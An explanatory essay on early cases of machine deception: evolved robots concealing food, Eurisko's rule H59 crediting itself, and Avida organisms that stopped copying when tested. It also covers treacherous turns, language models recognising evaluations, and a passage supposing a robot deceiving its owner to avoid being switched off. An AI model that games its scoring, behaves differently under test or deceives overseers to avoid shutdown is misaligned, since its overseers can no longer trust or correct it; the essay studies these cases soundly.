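While these writers reasoned about machines that nobody had built, researchers in Lausanne, Switzerland, were breeding simulated robots that came to mislead one another. Laurent Keller, an insect biologist, and his colleagues Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri and Stéphane Magnenat were studying how communication evolves, not feigned friendliness. The evolution of communication is difficult to study in highly social animals, which are slow to produce new generations and hard to breed in a laboratory.

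Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten robots at a time in a square arena three meters across. A food source and a poison source stood near two opposite corners. Both glowed red and looked the same from a distance. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one, which was gray for food and black for poison. For every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was on the gray disc and lost a point if it was on the black one. Each colony of ten went through ten one-minute trials.

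The robots could also switch on a ring of blue light, which the others could see with their cameras. Using the light carried no penalty in itself, but revealing the food's location could put a robot at a disadvantage, because only eight robots fitted around the food at once and they sometimes pushed each other off.

A small neural network controlled each robot. Two of its ten inputs registered food and poison, and the other eight measured red and blue light from four directions. Two of its three outputs drove the robot's tracks, and the third turned the robot's blue light on or off. A genome of 240 bits set the strengths of the 30 connections between inputs and outputs, with eight bits for each. The first generation had random genomes, so those robots had not been programmed to move or to recognize food.

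In each of 500 generations, the researchers selected 200 of the 1,000 robots as parents, then recombined and mutated their genomes to make 100 new colonies. In some populations all ten robots in a colony were clones, and in others they were unrelated. The parents were either the 200 robots with the best individual scores or every robot from the 20 best colonies. The researchers ran each of the four resulting treatments 20 times, starting from new random genomes. For comparison, they also ran matching populations whose blue lights were disabled.

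| Robots in a colony | How researchers chose parents | Where robots tended to shine | Colony performance, compared with disabled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food | Lower |

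*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri's 2009 doctoral thesis, gives the size of these effects. Working lights improved performance by 7 to 17 percent in the three cooperative treatments and reduced it by 4.7 percent among unrelated robots selected individually.

Cooperation didn't always produce the best signal. Among clones selected by colony, robots in 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. In the other eight, robots lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. The food signal worked about 30 percent better, but no population switched to it in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal while the others kept their old response would have sent them the wrong way.

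### Why only one treatment produced deception

A robot that lights up at the food attracts others, which may push it away. If the others are its clones, the points they gain help pass on the same genome. If the researchers select whole colonies, the robot's genome also benefits when its companions eat. An unrelated robot selected on its own score gets neither benefit. Staying dark gives it a better chance of keeping its place at the food. It gains little from its companions' low scores, because they are only nine of the 999 robots competing with it to become parents.

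In all 20 populations of this kind, robots tended to shine when they were far from the food. In 17 of them, robots were still attracted to blue light, though one might expect them to evolve to avoid or at least ignore it.

Floreano and colleagues suggested that the attraction came from an earlier stage of evolution. At first the robots shone at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so there was more blue light there than elsewhere, and approaching the light helped robots find food. Shining somewhere else became useful only once there were robots that would follow the light. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, which might suggest that the robots would eventually have stopped responding.

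The evolution took place entirely in a computer simulation that modeled the physics of real robots. Afterward, the researchers loaded evolved genomes into actual robots, small tracked machines with a camera and a ring of colored lights, and reported that these behaved as the simulated robots had. They supported this with a film rather than measurements. Running the whole experiment on hardware would have been impractical. At ten minutes per colony, a single population would have required one set of ten robots to run continuously for 347 days, and there were 80 populations besides the controls.

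### How the robots came to hide the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested the explanation for the lingering attraction. They evolved 20 populations of unrelated, individually selected robots, again in 100 groups of ten over 500 generations. The robots' networks had one more input than before, which brought the genome to 264 bits. In one experiment, the robots' lights had to come on at random, half the time on average, regardless of where the robots were. In the other, the robots' use of the light could evolve.

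The researchers needed a measure of how much the light revealed about the food. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view from the most blue light to the least, and noted which one the food was in. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> are the shares of time that the food spent in each rank, the uncertainty about its direction is *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, and the information in the light is

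*I* = (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4.

This is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if its rank is always the same. For example, it would be 0.12 if the food was in the bluest quarter 52 percent of the time and in each of the others 16 percent of the time.

When the robots had to emit blue light at random, the light was more concentrated near the food in every generation after the second. After the ninth, robots were reliably attracted to it. The light showed where other robots were eating, although nobody had designed it as a signal and no robot gained by emitting it.

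The second experiment began in the same way. The information in the light peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, by which time robots were crowding around the food, putting those that shone there at a disadvantage. Robots then evolved to shine less, especially near the food, and the information fell steeply until generation 46. Attraction to the light kept rising until generation 36, so for about 20 generations robots were becoming more responsive to a signal that was becoming less informative. From generation 53 on, they were much less likely to shine near the food than near the poison.

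As a group, the robots never hid the food completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent never shone their lights near it, but 11.2 percent did so more than half the time they were there. Responses to blue light varied just as widely. It repelled 32.6 percent of the robots, while 36.1 percent were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

Mitri and colleagues explained this as a process that weakens itself. While robots are strongly attracted to blue light, one that shines at the food soon draws others and loses points. As more robots go dark, the light becomes a less useful guide, so the others respond to it less, and a robot that shines at the food loses very few points. Selection then becomes too weak to remove the mutations that keep turning the light back on. The direct evidence for one link in this explanation is fairly thin. The correlation between the robots'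 attraction to light and the pressure to go dark averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

A further experiment cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its previous level after generation 250. Robots shone near the food a third less often, but the light was about as informative as before, because the robots had also become better at finding food and more of them were gathered there.

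Even a rare signal can be useful if the robots giving it are crowded together. If five robots at the food shine 12 percent of the time, while five others wander around and shine half the time, the wanderers produce about four times as much light. But they spread it over about 40 times the area, so the light is still roughly ten times as dense at the food. It is therefore reasonable for a robot to approach blue light, even though most of the light it sees comes from robots that aren't eating.

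This makes it harder to explain why working lights lowered performance at all. Mitri examined this in her thesis by comparing how robots responded to light with how well they scored. Nearly all of them (97.7 percent) responded in ways compatible with near-best scores. The other 2.3 percent were very strongly attracted to or repelled by the light and scored almost nothing. She attributed the fall in performance to this small group. By her figures, however, the group would lower the average by only about 2 percent, so it may explain roughly half of the 4.7 percent fall. In any case, most of the robots lost little or nothing by being able to respond to the light.

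### Relatives and strangers

Most animal groups are more closely related than strangers but less so than clones. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tried five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1, by mixing different numbers of clones in groups of eight. At each level, they ran 30 populations and selected robots individually. They measured the light's reliability with almost the same formula as before, but left out moments when a robot could see no blue light.

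As relatedness rose, the light became more reliable (correlation 0.58) and the robots collected more food. When the researchers made robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on performance, so the benefit seemed to come from the signals. Deducting points from robots for using the light gave similar results.

Among unrelated robots, the light was a less reliable clue to the food when other robots could see it than when they couldn't. When the robots were blind to the light, the accidental clue persisted because it made no difference to anyone's score. The comparison shows that withholding light at the food evolved because of its effect on other robots, not just as a side effect of how the robots' networks controlled movement.

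When emitting light carried no penalty, closely related robots lit up about as often as unrelated ones, but in more useful places. Someone counting their signals therefore could not have told which groups were honest.

Simpler simulations had already suggested that kinship matters. Mitri describes one from 2005 by Mirolli and Parisi, in which simulated foragers could evolve signals to show others which objects were edible and which were poisonous. The signals improved as the experimenters raised the chance that a forager was communicating with its siblings. Mitri considered the result only suggestive because Mirolli and Parisi hadn't analyzed it statistically. The simulation also measured the quality of signals, so it is better evidence about when honesty fails than about whether any forager benefits from a misleading signal.

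### Deception without intent

Biologists call a signal deceptive if it misleads its receiver to the sender's benefit, even if the sender has no plan and doesn't understand what it is doing. In one of Mitri's examples, great tits give false alarm calls that scare other birds away from crowded feeding spots. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that deception should be common in nature, because a mutant that successfully deceives others will leave more offspring.

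The Lausanne robots are a reasonable example, though a weaker one than the 2007 article suggested. It called their behavior "a deceptive signaling strategy". When Mitri reused the text in her thesis two years later, she dropped the word "deceptive", and wrote elsewhere that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but were concealing information. Concealment here means not showing rivals where the food is, whereas deception would mean sending them to the wrong place. The later results support her wording, since the robots came to shine less overall, with the largest drop near the food. However, robots that shone elsewhere may still have misled a few others.

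The robots meet none of the conditions for feigned friendliness. Their networks contain no goal, since the researchers kept the score outside them, and no plan to deceive. A robot also has no input for what another robot believes or whether it is looking. To hide the food, it needs little more than a strong negative connection between its food sensor and its light, which turns the light off on gray paper.

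Selection produced the robots' deception, whereas a more sophisticated machine would use a model of its victim. Robots that revealed where the food was had fewer descendants, so over the generations their behavior came to fit the responses of others without any robot predicting those responses. A developer who repeatedly keeps the programs with the best scores could likewise get concealment without asking for it, if concealment raises the score.

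The experiments don't show that such a process leads to a long-term plan or a hidden aim. A robot's only memory is a trace of its last contact with food or poison, which fades by half about every two-thirds of a second. It can't cooperate to gain trust and then turn on its companions, and it follows the same rule throughout a trial. It deceives other robots, not the people running the experiment, who can read its whole genome. By contrast, the robots that Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin later programmed to hide from a pursuer used a model of their opponent.

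### Robots that "learned to lie"

Newspapers and websites made the robots sound much more cunning than they were. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) claimed that they worked in groups and learned to trick "outsiders." But each colony had its arena to itself, and the robots that hid food hid it from members of their own colony.

*Robots Learn To Lie*, a post by garlicnation on the technology site Slashdot, summarized Gizmodo's report. It described three honest colonies and a fourth with "lying cheats" that signaled food when they found poison, then rolled over to the real food while the others went to their "battery-death." This account seems to mistake four treatments for four colonies. Each treatment had 20 populations of 100 colonies. The blue light also had no fixed meaning, so a robot couldn't use it to say "food." Unrelated robots did come to shine more often near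 poison than near food, but they also shone more often in the rest of the arena than near food. No robot died of poison, which only took points off its score until the minute was up.

"Learned" is also the wrong word, although Abrams used "learn" in the headline of a Discover magazine piece, *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*. A robot's connections stayed the same throughout its life, so it never learned anything. Changes happened between generations, when the researchers chose the parents and mutated their genomes.

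The science writer Ed Yong gave a much better account of the second study in *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (2009). He explained the accidental clue, the crowding and why the light never became useless, though he still called the robots "secretive." In her own short summary of the project, *The evolution of communication in robots*, Mitri says that selection led unrelated robots to suppress cues they had been giving by accident, and doesn't mention lying.

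## Programs that gamed or recognized their tests

The Lausanne robots misled only each other, but in two other early cases, programs got past the checks that people used to evaluate them. In one, a rule in Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko earned a top rating by crediting itself with discoveries. In the other, digital organisms evolved to stop copying themselves whenever Charles Ofria tested them.

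### The rule that took credit

Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would make discoveries by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. One rule was to generalize any operation that had often worked. Lenat described in *EURISKO* (1983) how the program treated heuristics like any other concept, so that one heuristic could modify another or create a new one. Each concept had a "Worth" of up to 1000, which changed as the program gathered evidence of the concept's usefulness. Other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to rules with a higher Worth.

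Eurisko was good at finding loopholes. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a national tournament for a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Nobody connected with the program had ever played the game, but Eurisko won the tournament, and it won again in 1982 after the rules changed.

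Lenat was happy for Eurisko to exploit the game's rules, because he wanted it to win, but it also exploited his scoring system. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what made it so good. They watched it and found that whenever a highly rated new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

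This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguards Lenat might add. He finally moved a small amount of code to a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the program couldn't change. He had wanted Eurisko to improve its own control code, but its attempts had always caused bugs, so he probably lost little by restricting it.

He was luckier with another heuristic, a rule to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. Eurisko chose that heuristic as one of the first to eliminate.

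People discovered what H59 was doing because they wanted to know how a rule had earned 999 points. If it had credited itself with only a few discoveries, it might have kept a respectable rating for much longer without anyone looking into it.

Eurisko came closer to pretense in the way it treated its users. They could make requests, but the program always decided what to do next. It also guessed what kind of person was using it. Someone who wrote *j* for the square root of −1, for example, was probably an engineer. Lenat wrote that AI researchers enjoyed seeing a program keep full control, but that with mathematicians Eurisko had to "simulate being a quite subservient program." It therefore misrepresented itself to some users, based on its guess about who they were. This was not feigned friendliness, because Lenat had designed the pretense and it hid no aim that he opposed.

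### What Yudkowsky took from Eurisko

Yudkowsky quoted Lenat's account of both bugs in *Creating Friendly AI* under the title "Wireheading 2". He listed them as a Failure of Friendliness, his term for an event in which an AI meant to be Friendly stops being so. Wireheading is when a system manipulates its own measure of success instead of doing what the measure is supposed to reward. Yudkowsky called this "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI" and suggested that H59 and Lenat's solution arguably marked the beginning of the field.

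He thought that sealing off the goal system, as Lenat had done, would probably work in the early stages of any AI but not in the long term. He proposed that the AI instead treat any change that referred directly to its goal system as possibly dangerous. An AI too simple to predict the results of such changes should make none. In practice this is the same ban as Eurisko's, but the AI would follow it because its programmers had told it that such changes would probably turn out badly. As the AI got better at predicting the results, it could make exceptions.

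Yudkowsky also denied that one part of an AI's goal system could promote itself at the expense of the whole. In his design, a higher-level process would make every decision solely according to how well it served the AI's overall goals. Eurisko's rules could alter its ratings without going through such a process, so H59 is not the counterexample it appears to be. An AI built to his design would still need to predict that false credit would distort its later decisions, and one at Eurisko's level might not.

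He treated H59 as a non-malicious failure, and his solution was meant for an AI that would avoid the mistake if it understood it. The solution would not help much with an AI that understood its programmers' wishes and had reasons to ignore them.

### Organisms that played dead

Exploits like H59's are common in programs that evolve. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field. In one from 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over ten seconds, hoping that they would learn to walk. Instead, they evolved to be tall and fall over. In another, from 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a system that would brake aircraft gently as they landed. It evolved to apply a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded no force.

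Anyone who watched Sims's creatures could see the trick immediately. Ofria's organisms were harder to catch because they behaved differently while he was measuring them.

The organisms lived in Avida, a software platform that Ofria, Christoph Adami and C. Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes each organism as a small program that copies itself one instruction at a time. An organism can earn extra processing time, and so copy itself faster, by doing tasks such as adding two numbers. Mutations occasionally change its instructions, so a population evolves without anyone choosing which organisms reproduce.

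Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. One way is to become robust, so that mutations do less damage. For example, a slow organism that makes six copies and loses two to mutations leaves more working copies than a faster one that makes ten and loses eight. To study robustness separately from the benefits of doing tasks, Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster.

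Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. The system deleted mutants that were faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population. Copying rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise.

He eventually discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test. They had evolved to recognize those numbers and stop copying themselves. The system deleted only mutants that copied faster than their parents, so an organism that didn't copy at all was safe. Its descendants could then become faster in the main population, because the test would still measure their speed as zero.

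Ofria changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random distribution as those in the main population. This helped, but the copying rates still rose. The organisms did the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, both in the test and outside it. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and, if it passed, could still benefit from the task later.

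Doing the task half the time is a good compromise between passing the test and benefiting from the task. If an organism does the task with probability *p*, it passes the test with probability 1 − *p* and then gets a fraction *p* of the full benefit. Its expected benefit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half and zero if the organism always or never does the task.

Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population. The system deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Organisms no longer benefited from stopping their copying during a test, because the system measured what they did outside it. Ofria could safely wait for the real behavior because a single fast organism did little harm and he could delete it at any time. The developers of a powerful AI might not be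 able to wait safely or delete the AI.

### When the experiment took place

The detailed account dates from 2018, long after the early warnings, but the experiment is much older. Ofria told a shorter version to the science writer Carl Zimmer, who dated it only as "not long ago" in Discover's *Testing Darwin* (2005). Muehlhauser's *Treacherous turns in the wild* (2021) connects it with research that Wilke and colleagues published in July 2001 as *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*. Ofria therefore probably ran the experiment in or shortly before 2001, although "not long ago" would be an odd way to describe something from four years earlier.

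On that dating, the experiment took place around June 2001, when Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, and his advice to assume that an AI could hide its thoughts didn't depend on it. In January 2005, a subscriber to a mailing list about artificial general intelligence recommended the Discover article about the experiment, and another posted the full text in reply. Yudkowsky's chapter on global risks, written in 2006, relied on the possibly apocryphal tank story, although Ofria's experiment would have given him a first-hand report of a misleading test.

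The two accounts differ slightly on what the organisms did when they recognized the test. In Discover, they stopped processing numbers, while in the 2018 version they stopped copying themselves. An organism that only stopped processing numbers would lose its speed bonus and look like an ordinary slow one. One that stopped copying would look dead, which should have seemed suspicious if it had many descendants in the main population.

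Ofria co-wrote the 2018 collection, so both versions come from the person who did the experiment. But Lehman and colleagues don't say how many populations evolved this behavior or how long it took. They asked researchers for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often programs learn to evade tests.

### The effect of feigned friendliness without the motive

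Muehlhauser called the Avida case a treacherous turn, by which he meant that a system learns to detect when people are testing it, hides an unwanted property during the test, and shows it afterwards. The Avida organisms fit this definition if evolution counts as learning, but H59 doesn't, because it assigned itself credit whether or not anyone was watching.

The definition leaves out an important part of Bostrom's idea, which is that the AI waits until people can't stop it. Ofria's organisms started copying again as soon as the test ended, when he could still delete them.

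The organisms also had no motive to feign friendliness. Nothing in their code represented an aim that Ofria could oppose, and they had no model of his beliefs. They could not have decided to "play dead", as Ofria told Discover they had. They only needed an instruction that stopped them when certain numbers appeared, and that instruction did not have to represent Ofria or the danger of deletion.

Still, the organisms came closer to feigned friendliness than the Lausanne robots did, because they could in effect detect from their inputs when they were being tested, and their behavior during the test misled the experimenter. Ofria's first test couldn't distinguish a slow organism from a fast one that had stopped, so passing it was no evidence that an organism was slow.

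The tank detector also did well on a misleading test, but only because its makers happened to take photographs in different weather. Avida's organisms evolved to behave differently in the test because Ofria deleted those that showed their speed there. If he had tested a sample of the organisms and deleted none, stopping during the test would have given them no advantage. His measurements would probably have stayed accurate, although they wouldn't have kept the population slow. Developers face a similar problem if they use one test both to decide which AIs to keep and to measure how they behave.

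Language models can now recognize many tests without having evolved to evade them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The study did not measure whether models behaved differently during tests. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may well recognize tests more reliably.

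## Robots and programs designed to deceive

Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out to build a robot that could deceive, which nobody had intended with the Lausanne robots or Ofria's organisms. They presented the first part of their work at a conference in South Korea in 2009. The full paper came out online in September 2010 and in print in 2011.

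Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, borrowed a definition from biology, in which deception is "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator." This definition covers both a grasshopper that looks like mossy rock and a spy with a cover story. Wagner and Arkin argued that even camouflage depends on facts about the victim, since colors that fool the eye won't hide anything from an infrared sensor. They therefore expected a robot to deceive better the more it knew about its victim.

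The paper's running example is a valuable robot on a military base that enemy soldiers are about to overrun. The robot has to hide, and it can leave misleading signs of where it went.

### When deception pays

The robot deceives only when two conditions are both met. Its interests must conflict with the other party's, because otherwise a true message would serve them both. Its outcome must also depend on what the other party does, or it would gain nothing by influencing them. The robot on the base meets both conditions, since the soldiers gain what it loses and it is safe only if they look in the wrong place.

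The program checks the conditions with an outcome matrix, a table of what each party gains or loses under every combination of their actions. From this it calculates one score for dependence and another for how well the parties' interests match. The second score runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 when one side's gain is the other's loss. Wagner and Arkin set the program to choose deception if dependence was above 0.49 and the match was below −0.33.

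Wagner and Arkin tried these rules on some well-known games. The rules called for deception in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates, but not in a game where both players do best by working together. These results agree with common sense, but Wagner and Arkin chose the thresholds themselves and said that psychological experiments would be needed to show that the rules match what people do.

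They also had simulated agents play 1,000 games with random payoffs. Only 19.1 percent of the games met both conditions, but an agent that deceived in those games earned significantly more overall than one that never did, even when its deception failed a fifth of the time. The simulation simply made the victim act on false payoffs, so it shows how much successful deception benefits an agent but not how a robot could achieve it.

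### A false trail in three corridors

In Wagner and Arkin's worked example, a robot hides in one of three corridors and the seeker can search only one. If the seeker finds the hider, it gains 10 points and the hider loses 10. Otherwise, the payoffs are reversed. The hider has picked the left corridor at random. A seeker that guesses has a one in three chance of finding it and would average about −3.3 points, while the hider would average about +3.3.

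The hider then makes muddy tracks that lead to the center corridor. Wagner and Arkin use "true matrix" for the table of real payoffs and "induced matrix" for the table that the seeker believes after seeing the tracks.

| Corridor the seeker searches | Hider's real payoff | Seeker's real payoff | Payoff the seeker expects after seeing the tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Center | +10 | −10 | +10 |
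| Right | +10 | −10 | −10 |

A seeker that trusts the tracks goes to the center, and the hider gets its 10 points.

To choose a signal, the program first calculates a target for the seeker's beliefs. It finds the search that would hurt the hider, subtracts 20 from the seeker's payoff for it, and adds 20 to the payoffs for the other searches. In the example, the left corridor then looks like a loss and the other two look like wins. Next, the program uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, to predict how each signal it can produce would change the seeker's beliefs. It picks the signal whose predicted effect comes closest to the target.

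In one such calculation, the hider leaves heat, sound and tracks in the right-hand corridor. The program predicts that the seeker will put the chance that the hider is there at 93 percent, and the chance for each of the other two corridors at a little over 3 percent. At those odds, searching the right-hand corridor seems worth about 8.6 points on average, and searching either of the others about −9.3.

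### Hide-and-seek trials

Wagner and Arkin first tested the program in a simulation. Each seeker had some combination of an infrared sensor, hearing and vision, or none of them. The hider could leave a false heat source, sound or set of tracks. Before choosing, it could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about the seeker's sensors, and the seeker always answered honestly. The hider escaped 78 percent of the time when it asked nothing and 95 percent when it asked all three. Wagner and Arkin give margins of error of 5 points or less, which seems narrow for the 30 runs they describe at each setting, unless each run included several games.

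The 95 percent figure is close to the maximum possible. One of the eight types of seeker had no sensors, so the hider could not mislead it, but it still missed the hider two times in three by chance. If the hider had fooled the other seven types every time, its overall success rate would have been about 96 percent. Having sensors made a seeker worse at the game because it treated whatever it sensed as true.

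For the physical trials, Wagner and Arkin used small wheeled robots with cameras. Colored markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and a robot usually knocked some over on its way. Each robot first drove to every hiding place ten times and recorded which markers fell. To deceive the seeker, the hider drove toward one place, knocked over markers along that route, and then changed course for another. The seeker used the markers to choose where to search.

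The hider escaped in 15 of 20 trials, or 75 percent. That is only slightly better than the 67 percent it could expect against a seeker that guessed, and luck alone would produce a result at least this good about 30 percent of the time. The results are more convincing when the trials are separated by whether the hider left the pattern it intended. It did so in 13 trials, and the seeker went to the wrong place every time. A guessing seeker would do that only about once in 200 sets of 13 trials. The hider left the wrong pattern in the other seven trials and was found in five of them, each time because it had missed a marker it meant to hit or hit one by accident.

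The seeker was easy to deceive, however, because it never considered that the trail might be false. Neither robot revised its model of the other between games, because Wagner and Arkin wanted to avoid a contest between learning programs. A seeker that knew the trail always led to the wrong place could have ruled that place out and found the hider half the time, which is better than guessing. To deceive a seeker like that, the hider would sometimes have to leave a trail to its real hiding place.

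### Programs that lie to a listener

The hider's model of the seeker consisted of little more than the seeker's sensors, possible searches and payoffs. Since the 1990s, a group of Italian researchers had been writing programs that took more account of what the victim believed. Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis described agents that deceive each other to get help in *Deceiving in GOLEM* (1998). According to *The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013), these agents want to build different structures from the same set of blocks. An agent can lie about its abilities, its goals or even its personality, but not about the requests it has made, because that would require it to reason about how the other agents reason.

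*Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* (de Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues, 2003) challenged the common assumption that programs communicate sincerely. The researchers built a simulator called "Mouth of Truth", in which a sender plans a message by considering what would make the receiver believe it, such as its plausibility. They applied it to a simplified version of the imitation game, in which Turing had suggested that a machine could make deliberate arithmetic mistakes. An evaluation study supported their method but led them to revise part of it.

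The sender doesn't have to lie about the fact it wants to hide. In an example from Dias and colleagues, a sender that wants the receiver to doubt that it rained can claim that the floor outside is dry. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it rained, and that the floor would be wet 95 percent of the time after rain and 10 percent of the time otherwise. If the receiver believes the claim, its estimate of the chance that it rained falls to about 11 percent.

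This works only if the sender knows how the receiver connects the two facts. "Mouth of Truth" assumes the receiver has the same beliefs and rules of reasoning as the sender. A receiver who knew the floor was under a roof would learn nothing about rain from hearing that the floor was dry. Wagner and Arkin's hider took a similar risk when it used its own practice drives to predict how the seeker would read the markers. The hider had knocked over the red marker on all ten of its drives to the center, while the seeker had done so on only five. The trick could still work because both robots associated that marker mainly with the center.

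Dias and colleagues wrote a program that also models what others think of it. It plays Werewolf, a party game in which one player is secretly the werewolf and the rest try to identify and expel that player. The program can represent that another player suspects it and plan to change that player's mind. With three players, it needs six models of other players' minds to reason two levels deep, and 30 to reason four levels deep. Dias and colleagues report results consistent with the idea that two levels support deception better than one.

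The rules of Werewolf require something much like a treacherous turn. The werewolf pretends to be an ordinary villager until the others no longer outnumber it, then announces that it is the werewolf. But the program plays this way because its designers gave it the role, and every player knows that someone is lying.

### Whose aim the deception serves

These systems differ from the evolved ones mainly in having a model of the victim. If Wagner and Arkin's simulated hider learned that the seeker could hear but not see, it could switch from false tracks to false sounds before the game began. The Lausanne robots could adapt to different companions only over many generations.

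None of these systems had an aim hidden from its own makers, so none was feigning friendliness. Wagner and Arkin told the hider to avoid the seeker, gave it the payoffs, and could read every step of its calculation. The hider concealed its location but not its aim from the seeker, since both were playing hide-and-seek. The agents in GOLEM came closer because they could misrepresent their goals to get help, but they misled other agents rather than the researchers who wrote them.

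Wagner and Arkin's two conditions for deception do not exempt a robot's owners, though. If a robot scored points for staying switched on and its owner wanted to switch it off, their interests would conflict and the robot's score would depend on the owner. The program would then call for deception. The robot would still need a model of the owner and a signal that the owner would believe, and the Georgia Tech robots had neither. But their designers avoided the problem only by limiting what the robots knew and could do.

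Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on both GOLEM and "Mouth of Truth", expected some machines to deceive the people they served. His *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, whose argument appeared in a journal as *Artificial liars* (2000), gave several examples of useful deception. A database might give false answers to an unauthorized user, a bargaining program might hide how much its owner would pay, and a personal assistant might mislead its own user for the user's long-term good. The assistant is the most troubling example because its user can't easily tell whether it is acting for his benefit or someone else's. Castelfranchi asked whether designers could reduce the incentive to lie in societies of programs, and what safeguards people would have.

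### The reaction to deceptive robots

A September 2010 press release from Georgia Tech, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, opened with a robot that escapes an enemy soldier by leaving a false trail. It compared the scene to the *Terminator* films and described it as the experiment's scenario, although the robots in the experiment hid only from other robots. In *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin recalls that Time named the work one of the 50 best inventions of 2010. New York Magazine called it "a stunning display of hubris", and a writer for Wired thought the researchers might have made "a terrible, terrible mistake."

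Wagner and Arkin had themselves warned in their paper that other people might use the techniques for "nefarious purposes". They urged researchers and professional societies to discuss, before such robots became common, whether their designers needed rules. Arkin later pointed out that there were still no guidelines, and he worried that people might eventually be unable to trust their own devices.

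Arkin took no position on whether robotic deception was right or wrong. The US Navy had funded the research. He thought most people accept deception in war, but he asked how anyone could confine it to war. Kant's ethics treats lying as fundamentally wrong, but a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, might approve of a robot that lied to calm a panicking disaster victim or help care for a patient with dementia.

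These kinder examples don't fit the Georgia Tech program very well. A rescue robot's goals mostly match those of the person it is rescuing, so under the program the robot would usually be honest. The definition also requires that the deceiver benefit. Wagner's later chapter, *Lies and Deception*, addresses this by separating lies from deception. He calls a lie that helps the listener at the liar's expense "prosocial" and doesn't count it as deceptive. The distinction is tidy, but it might not matter to the person being rescued if she found out about the lie.

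Ethicists disagree about whether a robot can deceive someone by accident. Sorell and Draper (2017) proposed that deception requires someone to create a false belief intentionally. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that people who believe a social robot cares about them have been deceived, even if nobody intended them to believe it.

Researchers have recently begun to ask the public about deception by robots. For *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero, Dula and colleagues had 498 people each read one of three stories. In the first, a robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her husband will be home soon, although it knows he is dead. In the second, a cleaning robot in a rented house secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot that can't feel anything complains to a coworker that it will be sore tomorrow. People generally approved of the lie about the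 husband but not of the other two deceptions. They rated the secret filming as the most deceptive and approved of it least.

Many of those who read about the filming also blamed someone other than the robot. That seems reasonable, since a cleaning robot probably has no use of its own for the video. However, each kind of deception appeared in only one story, and people might have objected to the filming mainly because it invaded the guest's privacy.

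*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) tested a harmless trick on 91 people in person. Ice cream vendors in Turkey tease customers by offering a cone and snatching it away several times before handing it over. The researchers built a robot arm that did the same with a fake cone, and compared this with a simple handover. People enjoyed the teasing more and found the robot more competent, but they trusted it less and felt less safe. They could see the trick as it happened, and they got the cone in the end. If a robot deceived them without their noticing, they would have no such reason to trust it less.
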